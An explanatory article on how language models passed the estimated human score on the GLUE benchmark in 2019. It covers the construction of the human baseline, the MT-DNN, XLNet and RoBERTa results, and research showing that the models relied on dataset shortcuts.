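# How language models passed the human score on the GLUE benchmark in 2019

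## The GLUE test and the making of its human score, April 2018 to May 2019

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, is a set of nine English-language tests for computer systems that process text. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind released it in April 2018. A system that takes all nine tests receives a single GLUE score out of 100. An estimated human score of 87.1 appeared on the leaderboard in February 2019. On 6 June 2019 a system from Microsoft reached 87.6, and three others passed the human score later that summer. Whether machines had become better than people at reading in any meaningful sense depends a good deal on what the 87.1 measured.

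### Nine tasks and one average

Most language systems at the time were built for a single task and did poorly on text unlike their training data. Wang, Singh and colleagues introduced the test in *GLUE* (2018) to encourage systems with a more general command of English. They used existing datasets where they could, and chose ones that differed in size, difficulty and kind of text. Some tasks have hundreds of thousands of training examples, while one has only 634. Wang and colleagues expected that a system would need to use what it learned from the large tasks to do well on the small ones.

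| Task | What the system must decide | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Whether a string of words is a possible English sentence | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | Accuracy |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
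| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither | 393,000 | Accuracy on two test sets |
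| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 108,000 | Accuracy |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | What a pronoun refers to | 634 | Accuracy |

The items are short. *Task-Independent Sentence Understanding Models*, a 2019 talk by Bowman, the NYU linguist behind the project, includes this example from WNLI: "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry." The reader must decide whether it follows that Joan was hungry. It does, but the reader has to know something about candy and hunger to see that "she" is Joan.

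To enter, a developer runs a system on the test items and uploads its answers to the GLUE website, which holds the correct labels and returns a score for each task. If the developer agrees, the result goes on a public leaderboard. For CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, Wang and colleagues obtained the test labels privately from the datasets' creators, so that nobody could train on them. The site also offers a diagnostic set, which does not count towards the score.

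The GLUE score is the unweighted mean of nine task scores. If a task has two metrics, its score is their mean. WNLI, with about 146 test items, therefore counts as much as QQP, with 391,000. The tasks use different kinds of metrics, so the GLUE score is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Accuracy is the share of right answers. The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing, and GLUE multiplies it by 100. F1 combines the share of pairs marked as paraphrases that really are paraphrases with the share of real paraphrases that the system found.

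### From the first baselines to BigBird

Accounts of the best score at launch differ because they refer to different baselines. All of these baselines used a recurrent network, which takes in a sentence word by word, with ELMo, a set of word representations from a language model. An early version of Wang and colleagues' own paper gives 60.3 for such a network trained separately on each task. In June 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, listed 64.8 for a single-task version with attention added and 68.9 for one trained on all the tasks together. The 68.9 fits the "no higher than 69" in Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* The highest figure, 70.0, comes from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), the source of the human score. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks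 via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding*, by Liu, He and colleagues (2019), reproduces a leaderboard entry that matches this figure, for a recurrent network with ELMo and attention.

After that, the score rose because of pretraining, which means training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text before training it on any particular task. Radford and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a network called GPT to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it for each task by adding a small output layer and continuing to train the whole network on that task's labelled examples. GPT scored 72.8.

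Google's BERT followed in October 2018. GPT predicted each word using only the words to its left. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained their network to use the context on both sides. They picked 15% of the word pieces in a passage at random, hid most of them, and had the network recover the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The pretraining text was 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and the larger version of the network had 340 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on a GLUE task took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, and Google released the code and trained weights, so anyone could build on the model.

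GLUE had no human score at this point. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that on many tasks BERT was close to what the researchers had thought would be the limit. He and his doctoral student Nikita Nangia set out to measure how well people did on the benchmark.

At Microsoft, Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, trained one BERT-based network on all the GLUE tasks together before fine-tuning it on each. This system, MT-DNN, scored 82.7 on 25 February 2019, and the table reporting that score already lists human performance at 87.1. Liu and colleagues then trained an ensemble of three networks for each of four tasks and averaged the probabilities within each ensemble. They trained a single network to reproduce these averages as well as the correct labels, and it had reached 83.7 by 1 April, ahead of ALICE at 83.3.

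By 24 May 2019 the top entry was Microsoft's "BigBird", at 83.9. Nangia and Bowman cite the MT-DNN paper for it, and its CoLA, SST-2 and RTE scores match those of the April network. Its MNLI scores match those of an MT-DNN ensemble, so BigBird was probably an ensemble too. It is unrelated to Google's model of the same name, which OpenCodePapers' *natural language inference on multinli* dates to July 2020.

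### Twenty examples and five votes

Human figures already existed for some of the tasks, but researchers had produced them in different ways. For CoLA, five linguistics doctoral students had voted on 200 sentences. RTE had only rates of agreement between annotators. Nangia and Bowman wanted figures they could compare with one another and with the leaderboard scores, so they used the same procedure for all nine tasks.

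Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers, people with no special expertise who label examples online for pay, through a platform called Hybrid. Workers first read short instructions for one task and then labelled 20 practice examples, five to a page. A button at the bottom of each page revealed the correct labels. Anyone who got fewer than 65% right could not go on, but the filter was weak because workers could look at the answers and change their own. Nangia and Bowman meant it only to ensure a reasonable effort. Workers earned an average of $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 for the main work.

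For the main labelling, they drew 500 test items at random from each task except WNLI, for which they used 145 of the 147 available. Five workers labelled each item, producing more than 20,000 labels in total. The answer with the most votes became the human answer. About 2% of the MNLI items ended in a tie between two of the three labels, so they chose whichever of the two was more common in the development data. For STS-B, where the answer is a number, they averaged the five ratings. The GLUE organisers then scored these answers privately, because the website accepts only complete test sets.

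The table gives the results. For tasks with two metrics, it shows the human scores as published and then their average. The BERT and BigBird columns show the average.

| Task | People, as published | People | BERT | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 80.8 / 86.3 | 83.55 | 87.35 | 89.65 |
| STS-B | 92.7 / 92.6 | 92.65 | 87.05 | 89.25 |
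| QQP | 80.4 / 59.5 | 69.95 | 80.7 | 81.15 |
| MNLI | 92.0 / 92.8 | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.65 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Average | | 87.05 | 80.5 | 83.9 |

The nine human scores average 87.05, which the leaderboard shows as 87.1. People scored higher than both systems on six tasks. The widest gap was on WNLI, where no system had yet done better than always giving the more common answer. The systems already scored higher than people on MRPC, QQP and QNLI, although BigBird's QNLI score comes from a revised test set that the workers never saw.

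With a sample of 500 items, sampling error alone on RTE is about two points either way at the 95% confidence level. Averaging nine tasks reduces it, probably to around one point, but Nangia and Bowman published no confidence interval for the human score of 87.1.

### Why the estimate was conservative

Nangia and Bowman called their figure a conservative estimate, meaning that people could do better. The clearest case is the Quora questions, where people scored 80.4 in accuracy and 59.5 in F1, against 89.6 and 72.7 for BigBird. This gap is weak evidence that BigBird was better at telling whether two questions are the same, because the labels were inconsistent when one question was a narrower form of the other. The dataset treats preparing for a job interview and preparing for one's first job interview as the same question. But it treats the question of which countries offer free education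 to Indian students as different from the question of which European countries do. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the instructions behind the dataset and could not infer a simple rule from the examples, so they could not give their workers one. BigBird could learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 labelled pairs. If people had matched BigBird on this one task, the human average would have been 88.3.

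The CoLA scores also suggest this. The doctoral students had scored 71.3, and the crowdworkers scored 4.9 points lower. The crowdworkers' instructions asked whether the speaker of a sentence sounded like a native speaker of English, and did not mention grammar.

Nangia and Bowman also looked at the items on which all five workers agreed. Workers would tend to disagree where the instructions were unclear, so keeping only unanimous items should remove many of those cases. On these items people averaged 93.7. BERT averaged 83.5, a rise of only three points, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. People overtook BERT on MRPC and trailed it by only three or four points on QQP, much closer than before. This supports the complaint about vague labelling rules, but 93.7 is not a better estimate of human performance on GLUE, because choosing items by human agreement removes the ones people find hard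 but keeps many that BERT finds hard.

### What a majority vote measures

In one respect the procedure was generous to people. A vote among five is usually more accurate than the voters. Suppose that each worker is right on 80% of yes-or-no items and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of the five are right is then

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

That is almost exactly the human score on RTE, so the 93.6 is compatible with workers who each got about one item in five wrong. Real mistakes are not independent, because a hard item can mislead several people at once, so a typical worker was probably more accurate than that. The published scores do not show how much more accurate, or how much workers differed from one another. The overall human score of 87.1 on GLUE comes from panels whose members could change from item to item, so it is not any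 one person's score.

Voting also does not correct mistakes that most people share. If four workers out of five read the Quora rule in a way that the dataset's makers did not intend, the majority is wrong every time. So voting raised the human score where errors were scattered but left it low where the instructions misled most workers. It is therefore hard to say whether 87.1 is too high or too low as an estimate of one careful reader's score. Voting is easier to defend when the human score is compared with the leaderboard, since an ensemble combines the predictions of several models in much the same way.

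### Objections, and the case for a rough number

Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, made the best-known case against reading such figures as measures of human ability. They point out that the computer that beat people at chess played Garry Kasparov, whereas language researchers often announce that a system has passed a vague "human baseline". They examined several benchmarks and found that people and systems had answered different sets of items, that annotators' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, that details about them were often missing, and that some of the "correct" labels were wrong. They argue that a system can learn patterns that lead it to a faulty label, but a person has no way to do this.

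Some of these objections apply less to GLUE than others. Tedeschi and colleagues' examples include Nangia and Bowman's RTE score, which rests on 500 of 3,000 test items, but a random sample of that size is noisy without favouring either side. Nangia and Bowman also published their pay rates and instructions. The objections about faulty labels and unequal preparation are more serious, and the Quora result supports them. Tedeschi and colleagues find no real evidence either that the systems are superhuman or that people are still better.

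Later work has turned such complaints into requirements. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) summarises it, found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Nangia and Bowman name their platform but give neither the number of workers nor their backgrounds. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* also proposes comparing a system with the whole distribution of human performance, because a majority vote hides that distribution.

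*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI system. Matching conditions was impractical for GLUE because people could not be expected to study 364,000 pairs of questions. Nangia and Bowman instead gave BERT fewer training examples. With at most 5,000 per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, and with 500 it fell to 68.5. On both paraphrase tasks, BERT fell below the crowdworkers when limited to 1,000 examples. Even 500 examples is 25 times the number the workers saw, although the workers already knew English.

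There is still a good case for the rough number. Many benchmarks have no human score at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, counted 146 that gave a human baseline and 305 that did not. *HumanVQA* (2026) found a human baseline in 49 of 101 reports on tests that combine images and language, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the participants. A demanding standard could easily mean fewer baselines. Nangia and Bowman also did not need great precision, because they wanted to know the headroom, or how far the best system still was from the human score. With BigBird at 83.9, a true human score of 86 or 90 would have led to much the same decision. They judged the headroom to be "quite limited", and by the time their paper appeared they and their colleagues had already prepared a harder successor, SuperGLUE.

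## How three systems passed 87.1, June and July 2019

BigBird was 3.2 points short of the human score of 87.1 on 24 May 2019. On 6 June a newer version of Microsoft's MT-DNN passed the human score with 87.6. XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, had 88.4 by early July, and RoBERTa, from Facebook and the University of Washington, had 88.5 by 25 July. Alibaba's ALICE was still below 87.1 in the middle of September, although lists of the systems that passed the human score that summer often include it by mistake.

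The table gives task scores from the 25 July leaderboard, as *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) reported them. All four entries are ensembles. The table includes only one of the two metrics for MRPC, STS-B and QQP, so the columns do not average to the GLUE scores in the last row.

| Task | People | ALICE | MT-DNN | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
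| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| MRPC (F1) | 86.3 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| STS-B (Pearson) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 80.4 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 88.05 | 87.65 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 83.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| GLUE score | 87.1 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

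People still scored higher than every system on five of the nine tasks. The systems led on CoLA, QNLI and the two paraphrase tasks by enough to put their averages above the human average.

### MT-DNN and the pronoun task

MT-DNN has a small output layer for each task and one shared BERT encoder, the part of the network that turns text into vectors. Training examples from every task adjust the encoder, which Liu and colleagues at Microsoft argue makes its representations more general. Tasks with little training data gain the most. RTE, for instance, benefits from training on the much larger MNLI, a very similar task. Nangia and Bowman suggest that this is why BigBird scored 15 points higher than BERT on RTE.

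Joint training did not help MT-DNN on WNLI, where its score stayed at 65.1, the same as always giving the more common answer. When Microsoft announced the June result, it mainly credited a new method for WNLI. Microsoft's example was "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it presumably refers to the demonstrators. In WNLI, a system might have to decide whether the original sentence implies that the demonstrators feared violence.

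He, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning*, turned this back into a question about the pronoun. They matched the second sentence against the first to find the pronoun and the noun proposed for it. They then gathered the competing nouns and had the model pick the best. In their example, three items about a cookstove in a kitchen become one question with three possible answers. Choosing among candidates is easier than judging each one alone, and it raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.1% on their development data, the labelled items used to check a model before the real test.

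The model is a hybrid because it scores each candidate in two ways. For the first score it replaces the pronoun in sentence S with blanks, one for each of the N word pieces c₁ to c_N in the candidate. It then averages the log-probabilities that BERT assigns to those pieces:

P₁ = exp[(1/N) Σ log P(cₖ | S)].

The second score compares a vector p, for the pronoun in its context, with a vector c, for the candidate. W is a matrix of learned weights:

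P₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−pᵀWc)).

The final score is the mean of P₁ and P₂. Either one alone did two or three points worse. In an example from He and colleagues, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and somebody has to get "it" repaired. P₁ favors the roof, which they attribute to text mentioning roof repairs more often than tree repairs. Word frequencies help little in the example of the councilmen and demonstrators, and P₂ does better there.

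WNLI's 634 training examples were too few to teach a model much. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (May 2019), Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BERT on an older collection of similar but easier pronoun sentences, which raised its WNLI accuracy from 65.8% to 71.9%. They also made 2.4 million practice examples from Wikipedia by finding passages that use the same noun twice, hiding the second use, and offering other nouns from the passage as wrong answers. The method was crude, and 8.5% of the 200 examples they checked by hand had no clear answer. But training on both sets raised BERT's accuracy to 74.7%. To their knowledge, it was the first model to beat 65.1% on WNLI.

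Pengcheng He and colleagues trained their hybrid model on only the older collection, using 1,322 sentences, and it scored 83.6. A majority vote over the predictions saved after each of the last six passes through the training data scored 89.0.

### How much the half-point lead was worth

Each task counts for one ninth of the GLUE score, so MT-DNN's rise on WNLI from 65.1 to 89.0 added 23.9 / 9 ≈ 2.7 points. Without it, MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9. With 65.1 on WNLI, XLNet and RoBERTa would have scored about 85.6 and 85.8, so no system would have passed the human score of 87.1 that summer. The vote over six sets of predictions added 5.4 / 9 = 0.6 points, and without it MT-DNN would have scored 87.0, also below the human score.

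WNLI has only 146 test items, so each correct answer adds 100 / (146 × 9) ≈ 0.076 points to the GLUE score, and MT-DNN's lead of 0.5 points equals about seven answers. MT-DNN got about 130 right and would have tied the human GLUE score with 123. If the 146 items are treated as a random sample of such puzzles, the 95% margin of error is about ±5 points on WNLI, or nearly ±0.6 on the GLUE score. That is as large as MT-DNN's lead, before counting the error in the human score. XLNet's lead of 1.3 points, or about 17 WNLI answers, was safer.

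But WNLI was also the only reason people were still ahead in May. On the other eight tasks, people averaged 85.9 and BigBird averaged 86.2. This comparison slightly favors BigBird, which was tested on a revised version of QNLI on which BERT scored 1.6 points higher than on the original. Subtracting 1.6 points from BigBird's QNLI score makes the two averages almost equal. ALICE had a clearer lead, averaging 86.9 on the same eight tasks in the scores Alibaba reported on 21 May.

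So the date when language models passed the human score depends heavily on which tasks count. Without WNLI, they passed it in May. If people had matched BigBird on the Quora questions, the human average would have been 88.3. MT-DNN would then have fallen short, and XLNet would have led by a tenth of a point.

### Choosing the best sentence in QNLI

QNLI also became easier than its designers intended. Developers began to collect the sentences that might answer each question, compare them, and mark only the best one as containing the answer. Liu, Ott and colleagues write that this "significantly simplifies the task" and makes scores not directly comparable with BERT's, but they followed MT-DNN and XLNet in using the method for their leaderboard entry. The crowdworkers had judged pairs drawn at random, so they could not compare candidates in this way.

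RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the QNLI test set with ranking and 94.7 on the development data as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. The comparison is loose, because the first figure comes from an ensemble and the second from single models on different items. Even if ranking explains the whole 4.2-point difference, it added only about 0.5 to the GLUE score, and RoBERTa would still have had 88.0 without it. MT-DNN's lead over the human score was much smaller, and losing 4.2 points on QNLI would have erased nearly all of it. Its gain from ranking was probably smaller than that, though, because subtracting 4.2 points from its QNLI score of 96.0 would put it below plain BERT.

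### ALICE came later

The runner-up on 6 June had 86.3. Microsoft did not name it, but it was probably ALICE, which had the same score on 25 July. *StructBERT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2019) identifies ALICE as the leaderboard name of its own model. It reports that ALICE led the leaderboard on 21 May with 84.5, which is hard to reconcile with Nangia and Bowman's statement that the best score three days later was 83.9. ALICE's WNLI score rose from 65.1 to 80.8 between May and July, which accounts for 1.7 of the 1.8 points its overall score gained.

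*ALBERT* (2019) includes a copy of the leaderboard from 16 September that lists ALICE at 87.0. The task scores listed with it imply an overall score of only about 86.4, so one of the numbers is probably wrong, but both overall scores are below the human score. The final version of *StructBERT* reports 89.0 for a model built on RoBERTa. ALICE therefore passed the human score in mid-September at the earliest, and did so by building on RoBERTa, which had passed it in July.

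Alibaba's StructBERT added two pretraining tasks. Wang, Bi and colleagues kept BERT's hidden-word task, but they also shuffled the words in 5% of the three-word sequences in the text and trained the network to restore their order. The second new task replaced BERT's task of predicting whether one passage follows another. The network now had to predict whether the second passage was the next one, the previous one or one from a different document, with each equally likely.

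In a smaller version of the model, dropping the word-order task lowered accuracy on CoLA, the grammar task, from 85.8% to 81.7%. Dropping the sentence-order task lowered accuracy on MNLI from 85.4% to 84.1%, the same as BERT's. An experiment in *ALBERT* helps explain the second result. A network trained on BERT's original task correctly identified which of two consecutive passages came first only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. It had apparently learned to detect a change of topic, which is enough to spot a passage from another document.

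### XLNet and prediction in any order

XLNet replaced the fill-in-the-blank task altogether. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, saw two faults in it. The blanks never occur in the text that a system meets later, and BERT guesses each hidden word without regard to its other guesses. Their example is "New York is a city" with the first two words hidden. BERT learns from

log P(New | is a city) + log P(York | is a city),

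so nothing connects "York" with "New".

Yang and colleagues instead drew a random order in which to predict the words. Each word is predicted from those earlier in that order, whether they stand to its left or its right in the sentence. If the order is "is, a, city, New, York", XLNet learns from

log P(New | is a city) + log P(York | New, is a city).

The sentence stays as written, and the network receives each word's position. Over many random orders, the network learns to predict words using context from both sides, which was BERT's advantage over GPT. To make training easier, it predicts only about the last sixth of the words in each order. XLNet also keeps a memory of the preceding text, an idea from an earlier model, Transformer-XL.

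The paper appeared in June, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, give its 88.4 as the best GLUE score in early July.

### RoBERTa and the case for longer training

RoBERTa uses BERT's architecture and adds no new pretraining task. Liu, Ott and colleagues set out to repeat BERT's pretraining carefully and concluded that Google had stopped training far too early. They kept the hidden-word task and dropped the next-passage task, which made no difference or slightly hurt results in their tests. They hid different words each time a passage was repeated, and used full-length passages throughout. They collected 160 GB of text from books, Wikipedia, news and other web pages, compared with 16 GB for BERT, and processed about 8,000 passages at each training step instead of 256. Over 500,000 steps, RoBERTa was trained on roughly 16 times as many passages as BERT.

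They made these changes in stages, which helps separate the effect of more text from that of more training. For their own comparison, Yang and colleagues trained XLNet on BERT's text with BERT's settings. The table combines both sets of results. The last column is the mean development score on the eight tasks other than WNLI. All the models are about the size of the larger BERT, and none is an ensemble.

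| Model | Text | Passages seen | MNLI | Mean of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, as published | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| BERT, best of three variants | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| XLNet, BERT's text | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| XLNet, July 2019 | 126 GB | 1.0 billion | 89.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.0 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 | 87.9 |
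| RoBERTa, three times as long | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa, five times as long | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 90.2 | 88.9 |

The BERT rows differ in gigabytes because each team cleaned the same books and Wikipedia articles differently. The teams also repeated their runs in different ways, so score gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

RoBERTa's largest gain, 3.7 points in its mean score, came when Liu, Ott and colleagues applied their training recipe to BERT's own data. They took this as proof that the details of training matter. But the recipe also involved about three times as many passages as BERT had seen, so some of the gain must come from the extra training, and the experiment does not show how much. Adding ten times as much text, with the same number of training steps, raised the mean by only 0.1 points. Training five times as long on that text added another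 point. The extra text may still have been useful, because a larger collection may be what allows longer training to keep improving the mean.

XLNet's design did help at first. When trained on the same text with the same settings, it beat the best BERT variant by 1.7 points, although more than half of that gain came from RTE, whose development set has fewer than 300 items. A test on smaller models also suggests that the design helped. Transformer-XL trained on BERT's hidden-word task scored 84.7 on MNLI, against 84.5 for BERT, and training it to predict words in random order instead raised its score to about 85.5.

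Most of this advantage disappeared once both systems were trained thoroughly. Yang and colleagues later retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings and 158 GB of text, and it averaged 89.2 on the eight tasks, against 88.9 for RoBERTa. On RACE, a set of English reading exams with much longer passages, the retrained XLNet still led by 2.2 points. GLUE's items are mostly a sentence or two, so a memory of earlier text is of little use.

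## What the press reported and what the scores showed about understanding

Microsoft announced the June result in careful terms on its developer blog on 25 June 2019. In the post's title, Microsoft wrote that MT-DNN "Achieves Human Performance Estimate". It described 87.1 as a "conservative estimate" of human performance and called passing it a "milestone toward the goal of understanding natural language". Microsoft did not claim in the post that MT-DNN understood English or read better than people. Because the estimate was conservative, a system could pass it and still be worse than people.

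Some later accounts were slightly less cautious. Synced's *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score* left out the word "estimate" and gave the human score as 85.1, which made MT-DNN's lead 2.5 points instead of half a point. The research paper *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) credits RoBERTa with passing the human score first, although MT-DNN had done so seven weeks earlier.

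The result seems to have drawn little attention outside the field. VentureBeat's *Microsoft makes Google's BERT NLP model better* (2019) had covered MT-DNN in May, when the model was still below the human score. Apart from Microsoft's own posts, Synced's article is the only report of the June result that is easy to find today. Quanta Magazine published the longest account in October, under a headline asking whether machines that beat humans on a reading test really understand. The article gave critics a lot of space and compared BERT to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its trainer's unconscious cues. Wired's website reprinted it, so it probably reached more general readers than any other account.

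### Louder headlines about other tests

A similar result had caused much more excitement in January 2018, when models from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. People scored 82.30, Alibaba's model 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.65. Fortune ran a Bloomberg story under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Another headline warned that robots that read better than humans were putting millions of jobs at risk.

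An article in The Verge, reproduced on downes.ca, quoted that second headline and explained why such claims were misleading. The answer to every SQuAD question appears word for word in the passage. Percy Liang, one of the test's creators, said that a system asked when somebody was born could just look for dates. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, pointed out that the human score came from online workers paid a few cents per question and was meant to check the dataset's quality. In a report carried by Valley News, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the result a large step for the companies' marketing "but a small step for humankind". Much of this also applies to GLUE, whose QNLI task uses SQuAD's questions.

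Alibaba also announced in June 2019 that its AI had beaten humans at reading, but on a different test from GLUE. *Alibaba AI Beats Humans in Reading-Comprehension Test*, on the company's news site Alizila, was about MS MARCO, which Microsoft built from questions people had typed into its search engine, Bing. Alibaba's model scored 0.540 and people scored 0.539.

### A warning from GLUE's own diagnostic set

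People arguing about what the GLUE scores meant often confuse three claims: that the datasets contain shortcuts, that a particular model relied on them, and that the models understood nothing. A shortcut is a surface pattern that lets a model predict the right label without the skill the test should measure. A model can ignore shortcuts even when a dataset is full of them, and a model that uses some may still have learned a good deal about language.

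GLUE's designers had included their own check, a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to cover particular features of language, such as double negation. Every developer had to run their MNLI model on it. Wang and colleagues reported in 2019 that models had reached 0.42 on a three-label version of the Matthews correlation, against 0.80 for people.

Models had improved on double negation, but they did so badly on two other categories that Wang and colleagues called the categories "adversarial". These were sentences with "or" and inferences from a general statement to a more specific one, such as from "no dogs barked" to "no small dogs barked". So people were still far better at some kinds of inference when the systems passed them on GLUE's average score. The diagnostic scores do not explain how the same systems did so well on MNLI itself.

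### Shortcuts in the data

Part of the explanation is how people wrote MNLI. Annotators saw one sentence and had to write another for each of the three labels. To write a contradiction, they often used a word such as "not" or "never". A classifier can therefore beat chance without seeing the first sentence. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from the second sentence, and it got 54.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

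Word overlap is another shortcut. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while still relying on word overlap in other cases.

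Pham and colleagues tested whether GLUE requires attention to word order. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT on six of the yes-or-no tasks and kept only items that a model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of each label. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each item, so that "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" might become "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" On five tasks, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed the same, but on CoLA, the grammar task, accuracy fell to 51%.

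These percentages make the models look worse than they were, because random guessing would still get 50%. On RTE, the models kept 76% of their answers after shuffling, which means they lost about half of their accuracy above chance. The right answer to a shuffled sentence is also not always obvious. Pham and colleagues held that a system that truly understood language would reject such sentences or do no better than chance on them, but most people would guess that "thrilling film 's performances are the" comes from a positive review. Their other experiment is stronger evidence against understanding. When they swapped just two nouns, to get "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", the models kept 87% of their correct answers on the Quora pairs, even though such swaps often change the meaning.

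Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns instead, and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

A small RoBERTa kept 72% on MNLI, so it still got about 73% of the pairs right. Seven general-purpose large language models that were not fine-tuned on the task kept between 36% and 70%. All of these systems kept less than 30% on ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models. The most likely explanation for this difference is that MNLI has more clues left once the nouns are gone. The case that GLUE contains shortcuts is therefore very strong, at least for MNLI.

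### Whether the models used them

A model that relies on word overlap will do well on MNLI, and so will a model that works out what the sentences mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS to tell the two apart. Take these two pairs:

- "The judge was paid by the actor." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? It does.
- "The actor was paid by the judge." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? It does not.

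In both pairs, every word of the conclusion appears in the first sentence. A system that checks only for overlap outputs "yes" both times and gets the second pair wrong. HANS has 30,000 such items, generated from templates. The right answer is "yes" for half of them. In the other half, the overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. For example, one narrower version wrongly treats "The doctor near the actor danced" as implying "The actor danced".

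After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on it. On HANS, it was nearly perfect when the shortcut gave the right answer, but scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when the shortcut gave the wrong one. It got 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other kinds of item, scoring 39% when the first sentence joins two people with "and". Online workers averaged 76% on HANS and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well whether or not the shortcut gave the right answer, so they were probably not using it.

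BERT's failure on HANS seems to come more from the training data than from the network. Other research had found that the same version of BERT could tell subjects from objects, which it needs to do to make verbs agree. McCoy and colleagues argue that MNLI's examples did not show that this knowledge mattered for inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS. Some of the improvement probably came from practice on the templates. When they left certain kinds of example out of the extra training, BERT handled some of those kinds correctly and failed completely on others.

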